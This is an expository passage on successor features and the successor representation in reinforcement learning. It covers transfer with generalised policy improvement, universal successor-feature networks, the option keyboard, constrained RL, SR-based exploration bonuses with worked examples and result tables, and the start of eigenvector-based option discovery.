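In the first of their two experiments, the agent moved through a square area divided into four rooms, from one room to a goal in the farthest. The rooms held twelve objects of three classes, which the agent picked up by passing over them. Reaching the goal always gave a reward of 1. Picking up an object gave a reward between −1 and 1 that depended on its class, and the researchers redrew these rewards at random every 20,000 steps. Each new set of rewards was a new task, and the experiment ran for 250 tasks, or five million steps. In the simplest version, the agent received four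 features, one for each class and one for the goal, and had to learn their weights from its rewards. The researchers told all the agents when a task changed.

One baseline was Q-learning, a standard TD method that learns the value of the best action, and it started afresh on each task. The other, probabilistic policy reuse, also stored all its old policies. At the start of each episode it picked one, favouring those that had earned the most reward, and mixed that policy's actions with those of the policy it was learning. Barreto and colleagues found that the agent with successor features and GPI earned more than twice as much reward per task as policy reuse, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning. They averaged the results over 30 runs and tried 27 settings for policy reuse against nine for their own method, so poor tuning of policy reuse is unlikely to explain the gap.

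The researchers also had the agent learn the features. They trained a small network on the data that Q-learning had collected in the first 20 tasks. The network predicted the rewards of all 20 tasks from a few shared numbers, which then served as φ. Agents with these learned features reached good performance sooner than the agent with the exact ones. The researchers suggest this was because the learned features were active over most of the area, whereas the exact ones were zero almost everywhere and so provided little signal for learning ψ.

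Most of the benefit seems to come from GPI. When Barreto and colleagues switched it off, the agent used only its latest ψ, carried over from one task to the next. It still started ahead of policy reuse but ended up collecting reward at the same rate. Only the agent with GPI stayed ahead. They also tested the effect of adding 15 worthless objects from six new classes, which raised the number of features to ten, and of putting random noise on every feature. Both changes hurt performance, but gradually.

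The second experiment used a simulated robotic arm with two joints. Each task was to bring the tip to one of 12 targets, with a penalty equal to the remaining distance. The agents trained on four targets for 200,000 steps each, and the researchers tested them on the other eight. The baseline was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by Q-learning, which received the target's coordinates as input. The successor-feature agent used four networks, one ψ for each training target, and every step of experience updated all four.

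The agent's performance on each training target quickly rose to nearly the level of a DQN trained on that target alone. Performance on the eight test targets also improved, although the agent had no policy for them. However, its 12 features were the distances to all 12 targets, including the test targets, and it was given w rather than learning it. It had therefore been predicting the rewards of the test tasks throughout training. The experiment shows that a few policies can combine into useful behaviour for nearby goals, but not that the agent can handle a reward its designers had not foreseen.

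### One ψ and its old policy

Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent with a single ψ and no GPI on a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 1 at the goal. They compared it with an otherwise identical method that learned values directly. When the start and goal moved by one square every 400 episodes, the successor-feature agent lost much less performance at each change. When the goal moved round the four corners every 100 episodes, it needed 34.5 steps per episode on average, against 99.5 for the other method.

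But the second result depended on how the agent explored. After each change, it first moved completely at random, then gradually came to rely on its own estimates. When it instead chose actions at random 30 per cent of the time throughout, and the goal changed every 400 episodes, it learned the first task but failed the others, reaching the 200-step limit. It succeeded again when the first goal came back, because it had never unlearned the first policy. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that ψ can only provide a starting point when searching for a new policy. In their counterexample, as at the fork where an agent had once turned left, a change in the best action at one state changes ψ at the state before it.

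GPI partly solves this, because an agent that stores one ψ for each corner can return to any of them without relearning. But GPI would not help the first time the goal moves to a new corner. The only stored policy leads somewhere else, so its ψ contains almost no visits to the new goal, and from most squares all actions have estimated values near zero.

### A room that GPI walks past

GPI can also fail when every feature of the new task is familiar. In a variant of the shop example, the two shops are still one step from the start, but both now end the episode, so the agent can no longer visit one after the other. A room with both apples and bread is four steps from the start and also ends the episode. The path to it passes through a junction one step from the start and three steps from the room.

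The agent has learned the best policy for apples alone and the best policy for bread alone. At the junction, the apple policy can go back to the apple shop, two steps away, for 0.9² = 0.81, or on to the room for 0.9³ = 0.729. It turns back. The bread policy does the same for the bread shop. At the start, the stored predictions are:

| First action | ψ under the apple policy | ψ under the bread policy | Value GPI finds for w = (1, 1) | Best value possible |
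|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple shop | (0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bread shop | (0, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Junction | (0.729, 0) | (0, 0.729) | 0.729 | 1.312 |

Both policies come back from the junction and go to a shop, which takes three steps in all, so each policy's successor features are 0.729 for one item and 0 for the other. Under generalised policy improvement (GPI), the agent therefore goes to a shop, for a value of 0.9, although the room, which holds both items, is worth 2 × 0.9⁴ = 1.312.

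The theorem still holds, since GPI earns 0.9, the same as each stored policy. The bound on the loss is too loose to be useful. Here φmax is √2, the nearest stored task is at distance 1, and 2/(1 − γ) is 20, so the bound allows a loss of 28.3, and even an agent that earned nothing would satisfy it. The actual loss is 0.412.

This happens because GPI compares values that each assume one free action followed by a single stored policy. If the episode began at the junction, GPI would correctly continue to the room. One step further along the corridor, the room is closer than the shops, so both stored policies go on to it. Their ψ for continuing from the junction is (0.729, 0.729), which gives a value of 1.458, against 0.81 for turning back. The GPI policy is therefore better at the junction than either stored policy, but the predictions at the start don't include this improvement. If the agent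 learned a new ψ for the GPI policy, the entry for the junction would become (0.656, 0.656), and the next round of improvement would find the room. To learn this ψ, the agent needs experience of the junction, which it gets only by exploring or by replaying old steps.

### Enough policies for every task

Another solution is to store a better set of policies. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, asked which set makes GPI optimal for every w, and noticed that research on multi-objective reinforcement learning had already studied this question. If each feature is treated as a separate objective, ψ lists a policy's values under all the objectives, and w gives their weights. The answer is a convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every possible w. They prove that GPI over such a set is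 optimal on every linear task without further experience, and they bound the loss when the set is incomplete.

In the example with the room, the set has three policies. From the start state, the apple policy has ψ = (0.9, 0), the bread policy has (0, 0.9), and the policy that walks to the room has (0.656, 0.656). If the two weights sum to 1, the room is best when the weight on apples is between 0.271 and 0.729. Outside that range, one of the shops is best.

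Alegre and colleagues build the set by choosing training tasks one at a time. Their algorithm extends Optimistic Linear Support, which looks at the weights where the best stored policies tie, since a missing policy can improve on them most there. The apple and bread policies tie at w = (0.5, 0.5), where each is worth 0.45. Training on that task gives the policy for the room, worth 0.656. The new ties are at weights of 0.729 and 0.271 on apples. Training at those weights finds nothing better, so the set is complete and the algorithm stops.

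This settles the question in principle, but the set can be large, and the agent has to learn a best policy for each task the algorithm selects. The researchers also restrict the weights to non-negative numbers that add up to 1. They say this loses nothing, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy. That argument justifies fixing the scale of the weights, but not excluding negative ones. To make an object good in one task and bad in another, as in the four rooms, a designer has to add a negated copy of its feature.

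### One network for many policies

When GPI stores a separate ψ for each policy and evaluates all of them at every step, its memory use and computation grow with the number of tasks. Barreto and colleagues suggested adding a new ψ only when its w is far enough from those already stored. In *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (2018), Borsa, Barreto and colleagues replaced the collection with one neural network that takes a description of the policy as an extra input.

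The description is itself a weight vector, z, and stands for the best policy on the task with those weights. The network's output ψ(s, a, z) is the successor features of that policy. Separating z from w allows the agent to ask how well the policy for one task would do on another, which is ψ(s, a, z)·w. It chooses actions with GPI over any set of codes it likes:

π(s) = the action a with the largest max over z of ψ(s, a, z)·w

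If the set contains only the codes of the training tasks, this is GPI as before. If it contains only z = w, the network has to generalise to the new policy as neural networks do to any new input.

During training, after each step from s to s′ by action a, the agent draws several codes z, for example at random near the current task. For each code, it finds the action a* at s′ with the largest ψ(s′, a*, z)·z and moves ψ(s, a, z) towards φ(s) + γψ(s′, a*, z). This lets the agent learn about policies it has never followed. In the room example, it could learn the policy for z = (1, 1) while training only on apples and on bread, as long as it sometimes wandered down the corridor.

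Borsa and colleagues tested a similar case. A traveller in a new city can go straight to the best coffee place or the best restaurant, or take a small penalty to explore, which opens up five other places that serve both in different proportions. The policies for coffee alone and for food alone never explore, so GPI over these two is suboptimal for most of 50 test tasks with mixed preferences. The universal network was trained on the same two tasks, but with codes drawn from the whole range of preferences, and it quickly came close to the optimum.

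The larger test used a three-dimensional room of televisions, balls, hats and balloons, seen from the agent's viewpoint. The agent trained on four tasks, each rewarding one kind of object, and then faced new combinations without further learning. Some of these included negative rewards, which had never occurred in training. The universal networks did considerably better than a network that took the task as an input and predicted values directly. With the universal networks, GPI over the four training codes did better than using z = w alone. Adding w to the training codes sometimes made the results worse, especially with negative rewards. Borsa and colleagues attribute this to errors in ψ for the new code, which GPI's maximum can select. When they drew the training codes from a wider range, using z = w alone almost matched GPI, though these last results come from only three runs.

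The experiments fit the bound. Using z = w removes the distance between the task and the nearest policy, but it relies on the network being accurate at a point where it may have had little training. The codes of the training tasks are farther from w, but the network is more accurate at them.

### Changing the weights along the way

So far w has stayed fixed for the whole task. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) lets a second learner change it as the agent goes along. The keyboard image comes from Richard Sutton, who compared an agent's interface with its environment to a piano. Each stored policy is a key, and a weight vector that combines several is a chord. The learner picks a w, GPI turns it into behaviour, and when that behaviour ends the learner picks another. These behaviours are options, meaning that each lasts several steps and has its own stopping rule. The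 method adds a fictitious action that ends the option. GPI selects this action when its value is highest, so stopping is part of the same calculation.

In their foraging task, an agent moved around a grid and ate food that contained two nutrients in different proportions. The agent's levels of both nutrients dropped at every step, and it had to keep each within a target range. The reward was not a weighted sum of the nutrients eaten, because eating more of a nutrient could help or hurt depending on its current level. The agent first learned one option for each nutrient. The second learner then chose among eight weight vectors, in which each nutrient was wanted, unwanted or ignored, but not both ignored. It performed well with both sets of target ranges tested. Q-learning over single steps and Q-learning over the two original options each did much better with one set of ranges than with the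 other.

The other test used a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a target, which then moved somewhere else. The robot first learned to walk in three directions, 120 degrees apart, for eight steps at a time. The second learner could then choose any direction. Learning to control the eight joint torques directly was difficult because a reward might come only after a long run of lucky actions. Using the three original options made learning faster, and allowing combinations of them improved it further. With more directions to choose from, the second learner took longer to learn but performed better in the end. GPI, which evaluates every option on the combined goal, also outperformed a method that adds up the options' values, each under its own goal.

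Changing w would also let GPI succeed in the example with the room. If the learner starts with w = (−1, −1), the shops are worth −0.9 and the junction −0.729, so GPI sends the agent to the junction to put off the unwanted shop. If the learner then switches to (1, 1), the agent goes on to the room and collects 1.312. However, the learner has to discover this sequence by trial and error, and has to learn again for each new task. The option keyboard therefore removes the need for a linear reward but loses the ability to solve a new task immediately, which made successor features attractive. It also needs a sensible set of original options, which people designed by hand in this work. Machado and colleagues show that an agent can instead discover them from the SR.

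### The choice of features

A reward that is not linear in the features is a problem for ψ because ψ adds the features up. Suppose the only feature is temperature and the agent wants 20 degrees. Ignoring discounting, a path through two rooms at 20 degrees has the same total as a path through one at 10 and one at 30, so no weight on temperature can make the first path better. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) describes the general case, a bell-shaped reward that peaks at a preferred feature value, and notes that it can produce a large error. The paper's solution is to predict how often each feature value will occur instead of the sum of the values. Dividing the temperature scale into bands, with a feature for each, has a similar effect, because any preference over bands is then linear in the features. This takes more features, and with a separate feature for every state, ψ is the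 SR.

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound on GPI to cover this case. The extended bound has three terms: the distance from the new w to the nearest stored one, the error of the best linear fit to the reward, and the error in ψ. Storing more policies reduces the distance and more training reduces the error in ψ, but neither reduces the error of the linear fit, which depends only on φ.

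The choice of features therefore matters, and the designer usually has to make it before the agent encounters its tasks. Carvalho and colleagues list this as a disadvantage of successor features, since learning the features typically requires a separate mechanism. That mechanism might produce features that predict the known rewards but are unsuitable for learning ψ. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) uses the rewards of the training tasks as features. The method then handles any new reward that is a weighted sum of old ones, and the paper reports good policies on unseen tasks almost immediately. Di Ventura and colleagues describe a newer method, TD-JEPA, published in 2026, which trains φ and the predictor of ψ together with one TD rule. Forward-backward representations avoid fixing the features in advance by factorising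 the successor measure.

### Costs that change

A recent application uses the split between ψ and w to handle safety limits. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward, and must maximise reward while keeping each episode's total cost within a budget. A common approach subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and raises λ when the agent exceeds the budget. This is awkward for a method that stores values, because each change of λ changes all of them.

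The method in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* learns one set of successor features ψ and two sets of weights, w for the reward and c for the cost. At each step it takes the action with the largest ψ(s, a)·w − λ ψ(s, a)·c. Changing λ changes the agent's choices immediately, and if the costs change, the agent can start by relearning c.

The researchers tested this in a maze with one, two or three rooms, where each step in certain areas counted 1 towards a limit of 5. In a single room, the best existing methods reached the goal within the limit in over 80 per cent of episodes by the end of training, against about 70 per cent for theirs. Theirs was the only method to exceed 60 per cent with two rooms and 30 per cent with three. They had tuned their own method but left most of the others at default settings, and they suspect that many of the others explored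 too little. An otherwise similar method that learned values directly could do much better with two rooms when it trained for longer.

They then changed the shape of the costly area after training. Relearning only the reward and cost weights was often enough for the agent to find a way round a new, larger obstacle. It also found a path when they swapped the permitted and forbidden areas, although the old policy had avoided the squares the agent now needed. This is better than one would expect given policy dependence, but the environment has only two coordinates and four actions. Pretraining φ on random positions from the whole maze generally helped, particularly when the agent then retrained ψ. Without it, retraining ψ sometimes made the agent worse, probably because φ had never seen the previously forbidden squares.

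## Exploring by counting visits with the norm of the successor representation

An SR only covers states the agent has already visited, because every entry of M is learned from experience. To reach new states, most agents occasionally act at random, which works badly when rewards are rare. If the only reward requires twenty correct moves in a row, with two choices each time, a random agent finds it about once in a million attempts. An exploration bonus, an extra reward the agent gives itself for visiting little-known states, works better. The classic bonus shrinks as the number of visits grows, but counting visits doesn't help when each state is a screen image that may never occur twice. *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2020) uses the norm of the SR as a substitute for the count.

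### A row that fills up

The bonus depends on the norm of a row of M, which here is the sum of its entries. Adding up the TD rule for M over all columns gives a rule for this sum, N(s):

N(s) ← N(s) + η(1 + γN(s′) − N(s))

This is ordinary TD learning of value in an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step. If episodes never end, every state's true value is 1/(1 − γ), or 20 with γ = 0.95. The table starts at zero, so N(s) climbs towards 20 as the agent keeps visiting s, and a low N(s) means the agent has seldom been there. The bonus is 1/N(s).

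With η = 0.01, the first visit to a state whose successor is also new raises the sum to 0.01, for a bonus of 100. If the agent goes on to visit all states equally often, the sum after n visits is 20(1 − 0.9995ⁿ):

| Visits | Sum of the row | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 0.13 |
| 5,000 | 18.4 | 0.054 |
| Limit | 20 | 0.05 |

The sum is not a pure count, because its update rule also includes N(s′). When a new state leads straight to a well-known one, the first visit raises its sum to 0.01 × (1 + 0.95 × 20) = 0.2, so the bonus is 5 instead of 100. This may be an advantage, since a new state that leads back to familiar states is less worth exploring than one that leads to other new states.

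### Two small tests

Machado and colleagues added the bonus to Sarsa, a TD method that learns the value of each action using the action the agent actually takes next, a′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α( R + β/N(s) + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here α is the learning rate for values and β sets the size of the bonus. The agent updates M before Q, so it never divides by an N(s) of zero.

They used two standard exploration problems. RiverSwim is a row of six states with an easily reached reward of 5 at one end and a far larger reward at the other, which the agent can reach only by moving against a current. In SixArms, six arms lead from a central state to six others, and the most rewarding states are the hardest to reach. Each agent had 5,000 steps. The researchers tried 1,500 settings for each method, so Sarsa was tuned as much as the other method, and averaged the results of the best setting over 100 runs.

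On RiverSwim, Sarsa alone earned 24,770, about what an agent gets by collecting the reward of 5 at almost every step. With the bonus it earned 1,213,544. The best setting had β = 100, so the first visit to a state could bring a bonus of 10,000. If the 5,000 steps were spread evenly, each state would get about 830 visits, which brings the sums only a third of the way to 20. The agent therefore explored throughout with a partly learned M.

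On SixArms, the average rose from 247,977 to 1,052,934, but the paper gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2,311,617, more than twice the new average. That figure is probably a mislabelled standard deviation between runs. No run can earn more than 30 million, so with this mean the interval for 100 runs could be at most about 1.1 million. Either way, a minority of runs probably earned most of the total.

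### What the theorem proves

The half-learned sum is hard to analyse because it changes at every step, and the finished one is the same everywhere. Machado and colleagues therefore proved their theorem for a relative, the substochastic SR. Let n(s) be the number of visits to s and n(s, s′) the number of observed steps from s to s′. The ordinary estimate of a transition probability divides the second by the first. The substochastic version adds 1 to the denominator, as if the agent had once stepped out of the environment from each state:

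P̃(s, s′) = n(s, s′) / (n(s) + 1)

M̃ = (I − γP̃)⁻¹

The theorem is

γ/(n(s) + 1) − γ²/(1 − γ) ≤ (1 + γ) − ‖M̃(s)‖ ≤ γ/(n(s) + 1)

where ‖M̃(s)‖ is the sum of row s. The proof splits M̃ into I + γP̃ + γ²P̃²M̃. The first part adds 1 to each row sum. The second adds γn(s)/(n(s) + 1), which equals γ − γ/(n(s) + 1), and this is where the count comes from. The third part contains everything from the second step onwards, and the proof says only that it lies between 0 and γ²/(1 − γ).

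At γ = 0.95 that last range is 18.05 wide, while the term with the count is never more than 0.95. The theorem puts the row sum between 1.475 and 19.525 for a state with one visit, and between 1.949 and 19.999 for a state with a thousand visits, so it allows the less familiar state to have the larger sum. At γ = 0.1 the range is only 0.011 wide and the theorem does separate the two states, but this is of little use because the agent then looks barely one step ahead.

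The result is more encouraging in the special case where the agent has visited every state n times. Each row sum of M̃ is then exactly (n + 1)/(1 + (1 − γ)n), which increases with n. With γ = 0.95, it is 1.9 after one visit, 7.3 after ten and 16.8 after a hundred. But the agent needs the visit counts to compute M̃, so it doesn't need to recover them from M̃.

The evidence that the ordinary SR counts visits is therefore empirical. Machado and colleagues plotted the norm against the number of visits for the six states of RiverSwim, and it grew faster than the square root of the count but more slowly than the count itself. They also built an agent that estimates transitions and rewards and uses −‖M̃(s)‖ as its bonus. The table compares it with R-MAX, E³ and MBIE, three methods that learn a model, keep explicit counts and have proven bounds on how much experience they need.

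| Method | RiverSwim (millions) | SixArms (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Sarsa with SR bonus | 1.21 | 1.05 |
| Sarsa with default-representation bonus | 2.96 | 3.52 |
| Model-based, substochastic SR | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| R-MAX | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| E³ | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| MBIE | 3.3 | 9.3 |

The third row comes from Tse and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with the default representation, which is similar to the SR but includes rewards along the way. Their bonus is the logarithm of the norm of a row of this representation. Their runs of the SR bonus gave 1.21 and 1.07 million, close to the original results. The gain over the SR is statistically significant only on RiverSwim. Tse and colleagues find the gain surprising because a representation that is averse to negative rewards seems poorly suited to exploration.

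### Montezuma's Revenge

For Atari games, Machado and colleagues trained a neural network that turns the screen into a feature vector φ and computes both action values and successor features ψ from it. The entries of φ are never negative, and the network scales them to add up to 1. The target for the sum of ψ is therefore the same as for the sum of a row of M, which is 100 with their γ of 0.99. The bonus is 0.05 divided by the sum of ψ. As an auxiliary task, another branch predicts the next screen, which trains φ before any reward arrives.

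The argument for tables applies only loosely to neural networks. In a table, the row of an unvisited state stays at zero, but a network's output for a new image depends on what it has learned from other images, so the sum is not guaranteed to be small.

The experiments use six games with sparse rewards, the best known being Montezuma's Revenge. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), finishing its first level requires visiting at least 15 of 24 rooms and collecting three of the four keys, two of which the player must save until near the end. The results are averages over ten runs of 100 million frames. DQN is the standard deep Q-network. The pseudo-count method here infers a count from how much a model of screen images (PixelCNN) raises its probability for an image after training on it. Random network distillation (RND) gives a bonus for screens on which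 a network fails to match the output of a fixed random network.

| Game | DQN | Same network, no bonus | SR bonus | Pseudo-counts | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 32.4 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 29.4 | – |
| Gravitar | 118.5 | 1,078.3 | 457.4 | 275.4 | 790.0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 1,395.4 | 1,671.7 | 524.8 |
| Private Eye | 1,447.4 | 113.4 | 104.4 | 14,386.0 | 61.3 |
| Solaris | 783.4 | 2,244.6 | 1,890.1 | 2,279.4 | 1,270.3 |
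| Venture | 4.4 | 1,220.1 | 1,348.5 | 856.2 | 953.7 |

Machado and colleagues correctly stress that the SR bonus roughly matches pseudo-counts without needing a model of images, and that it beats RND in four of the five games they could compare. However, the third and fourth columns are the fairer test of the bonus, and the results there are weaker. The bonus made a large positive difference only in Montezuma's Revenge, the game the researchers had used to choose its size. In Gravitar, the agent scored less than half as much with the bonus as without it. On Private Eye, both versions did much worse than plain DQN, although DQN's scores vary widely between runs.

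The version without the bonus also lacks the SR and the next-screen prediction, so Machado and colleagues tested the parts separately on Montezuma's Revenge, with four runs each. Without the next-screen prediction, the agent averaged 100 points. With the prediction but without the SR and the bonus, it averaged 398.5. The full agent averaged 1,395.4, with runs between 400 and 2,500, and its worst run equalled the best run of either reduced version. Prediction alone accounts for some of the score, and the bonus for most of the rest. Replacing the sum with the Euclidean norm gave an average of 1,778.6, but the difference is within the variation between runs.

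The paper called these results state of the art for a budget of 100 million frames, but that was in 2020. They need careful comparison with other agents' scores, because some agents get help. The experiments in *TopoExplore* (2026) include Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of the places it has reached and returns to them to explore further. On Montezuma's Revenge, the archive distinguishes places by level, room, keys held and position, which a program reads from the game's memory, whereas the SR agent saw only the screen. A high score also doesn't always mean that an agent is exploring. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a bug in the game that lets an agent lose a key, collect a reward and return for another key indefinitely. An agent in this loop keeps scoring without seeing anything new, so the researchers had to detect the loop and steer their search away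 from it.

### Sampling imagined rewards

The SR can also support exploration without a bonus. In posterior sampling, the agent keeps a probability distribution over what might be true, draws one possibility at the start of each episode and acts as if it were correct. In *Successor Uncertainties*, Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018) studied what properties such a distribution over action values needs. An earlier proposal, the Uncertainty Bellman Equation, held that the uncertainty about an action's value should equal the combined uncertainty about the immediate reward and the next state's value, a property called propagation of uncertainty.

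They prove that propagating uncertainty is neither sufficient nor necessary. Suppose the agent draws the value of each action in each state independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same number within a state. It then picks any particular action with a probability of at most one half, however large or small the uncertainties are. It therefore carries out a given sequence of L actions with a probability of at most 2⁻ᴸ, which is no better than acting at random and is again about one in a million for twenty steps. Propagation isn't necessary because, for any model that propagates uncertainty, there is another that doesn't and leads to exactly the same choices.

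The draws need to be consistent from one state to the next, and successor features make them so. The agent learns ψ as usual and keeps a distribution over the reward weights w, computed by Bayesian linear regression on the rewards seen so far. A single draw of w then sets the imagined reward of every state. If the draw makes a distant state look rewarding, the values of all the actions leading there rise together, and the agent keeps heading for it.

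Janz and colleagues tested this on a tree in which only an unbroken run of L correct moves earns a reward. Their method solved large trees, while the Uncertainty Bellman Equation did no better than random actions. Bootstrapped DQN, which trains many value networks and samples one, also succeeded but needed about 25 times as much computation. Across 49 Atari games, successor uncertainties beat bootstrapped DQN on 36 and the human benchmark on 38. On Montezuma's Revenge the method scored 0, against 499.1 for the Uncertainty Bellman Equation, and on Private Eye it scored 133.3. Janz and colleagues acknowledge that the method may underestimate uncertainty because it accounts for uncertainty about rewards but not about its predictions of future states. They expect multi-step learning to help most on the hardest games.

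### A target that keeps moving

The SR bonus must change to drive exploration, so the agent's value estimates can become outdated during learning. The agent learns these values from rewards that include the bonus. By the time a large bonus has raised the values of distant states, the bonus itself may have shrunk, and the agent keeps seeking it until it has corrected those values.

The bonus also stops distinguishing between states at the fixed point, where every state has the same sum. Machado and colleagues count this as a strength, because a constant bonus doesn't change the best policy. But that sum is 1/(1 − γ) whatever the transitions are, or 20 when γ = 0.95. If a door opens between two well-known rooms, many entries of M become wrong while the sums stay at 20, so the bonus doesn't draw the agent to the door.

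The argument also requires that episodes never end. If they do end, each row sum converges to the expected discounted number of remaining steps. In the chain from A to B to C with γ = 0.9, the row sums are 2.71, 1.9 and 1, so the bonus converges to 0.37 at A and 1 at C. The agent therefore keeps getting a larger bonus near the end of an episode.

Another approach makes coverage itself the objective. Jain, Lehnert and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations*, add the agent's visits so far in the episode to the future visits that an SR predicts for each action. The agent takes the action for which the combined visits have the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Suppose an agent halfway through a four-step episode has visited X and Y. Going to Z and then W would spread its visits evenly over four states, for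 an entropy of 2 bits. Going back to Y and then to Z would give shares of a quarter, a half and a quarter, for an entropy of 1.5 bits, so the agent chooses the first. Because the best action depends on where the agent has already been, the SR has to take the whole history as input, and Jain and colleagues use a recurrent network for this.

Jain and colleagues compared their method with MaxEnt, which also seeks even coverage but chooses actions from the current state alone and relies on chance. Their method reached 20 to 50 per cent higher entropy within a single episode. In environments with two and four rooms, it visited every state, while MaxEnt visited 50 to 60 per cent of them. With two simulated robot arms, it covered close to 90 per cent of the fingertip positions, while MaxEnt covered about 50 per cent with one arm and 40 per cent with the other. The tasks are small, with five runs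 each, and they leave image inputs to future work.

Covering an environment evenly and finding its rewards are also somewhat different goals. In *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer* (2026), one version of the norm bonus, computed from an SR learned over options, covered the environment slowly but found sparse rewards more effectively than two bonuses based on the ordinary SR.

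Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, keep the reward fixed and change only the destination. Their agent learns to reach any goal state g it has seen before, always with a reward of 1 on arrival. The SR entry for g, learned under the policy that heads for g, measures how reachable it is. Since arrival ends the attempt, the entry is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps needed. The agent picks the goal with the highest score:

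score(g) = M(s, g) / n(g)

where n(g) is the number of visits to g. With γ = 0.9, a goal three steps away with ten visits scores 0.073. A goal twenty steps away with two visits scores 0.061, so the agent goes to the nearer one first. An unreachable goal scores 0, however rare it is.

M is only an estimate, so the agent may choose a goal it cannot reach. It therefore drops a goal once the estimated reachability falls below what it was when the agent chose it, since a correct estimate should rise along the way. For continuous states, the agent counts the stored states within a certain distance of the goal. Yang and colleagues tested this on gridworlds with traps and sealed rooms, classic control problems and simulated robots, with 20 runs each. Averaged over training, the agent had covered 86 per cent of the goal space, against 79 and 74 per cent for two recent methods and 40 per cent for random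 actions. In tests where the unreachable goals were known, the agent chose them about an eighth as often as an agent guided by novelty alone.

Because the method relies on counts, it has an old problem with images. Yang and colleagues say that counts, including approximate ones, fail when almost every observation is unique. The agent can also choose only goals it has already seen, and the score doesn't account for the states it would pass through on the way.

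### Novelty and information

All these methods except successor uncertainties reward the agent for visiting states it has seldom seen, or for spreading its visits evenly, whether or not it learns anything. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example in which this goes wrong. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently switches off a display, or play with the display, which shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent hears the alarm in either case, so it learns everything by inspecting that it would by playing, and more.

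Their pseudo-count bonus is 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the agent has seen an observation. Inspecting the alarm leaves the agent with almost nothing but blank observations, while the display keeps producing varied ones. Viteri and colleagues prove that over any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection. In a three-state example, they also find that every policy that maximises the entropy of state visits, the MaxEnt objective, goes to an uninformative random state and stays there. A reward for information gained about the world does favour inspecting the alarm.

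The result applies to policies that maximise the bonus exactly. A learning agent might inspect the machine early by accident, and its training data would then contain the answer. Viteri and colleagues did not analyse the SR bonus, but it seems to have the same weakness, because it depends only on how often the agent has visited a state and its successors.

A practical version of the problem is the noisy television, a source of random images that never become familiar. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes an agent that is rewarded for learning progress, so a source it cannot learn to predict soon stops earning it a bonus. On Montezuma's Revenge, it achieved what the paper calls non-trivial performance within 20 million steps, whereas RND needed 50 million.

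## Finding long-range behaviours from the eigenvectors of the successor representation

An exploration bonus can only draw an agent back to states it has already visited, so the agent still has to find new states by taking random steps. Random steps are slow to move an agent away from its starting point because each one is as likely to undo the previous step as to extend it. If an agent on a line of ten states steps left or right with equal probability, and stays in place when it steps into a wall, it takes 90 steps on average to get from one end to the other. On a line of 100 states, it takes 9,900. An option that moves in one direction until it reaches the end takes 9 steps on the shorter line and 99 on the longer one.

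A designer can write that option by hand for a line, but not for an environment nobody has mapped. *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2017) proposed a way for the agent to find such options itself, before it has seen any reward. The options come from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes how a random walk spreads, and the SR has the same eigenvectors.

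### The slow patterns of a random walk

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Multiplying a list e by the transition matrix P replaces each state's number with the average number at the next state. On a line of three states, A, B and C, with the same random steps and walls as above, the list (1, 0, −1) becomes (0.5, 0, −0.5), so its eigenvalue is 0.5.

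M has the same eigenvectors as P. If Pe = λe, then (I − γP)e = (1 − γλ)e, and since M is the inverse of I − γP,

Me = e / (1 − γλ)

With γ = 0.9 the three-state line gives:

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue of P | Eigenvalue of M | Eigenvalue of I − P |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 0.5 | 1.82 | 0.5 |
| (1, −2, 1) | −0.5 | 0.69 | 1.5 |

The constant vector is always an eigenvector, because averaging equal numbers leaves them unchanged. The second eigenvector contrasts the two ends of the line, and this contrast halves at every step. On a line of ten states, the corresponding contrast shrinks by only 5 per cent per step, and random steps take longer to remove it than any other difference between states. The states where it is highest and lowest are the hardest for a random walker to travel between, so they are good destinations for options.

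The last column is for the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the connections between neighbouring states. Its normalised form equals I − P here. Sridhar Mahadevan introduced its eigenvectors to reinforcement learning in 2005 as proto-value functions, which are features for estimating values. The 2017 method used these eigenvectors, so it needed a list of the environment's transitions.

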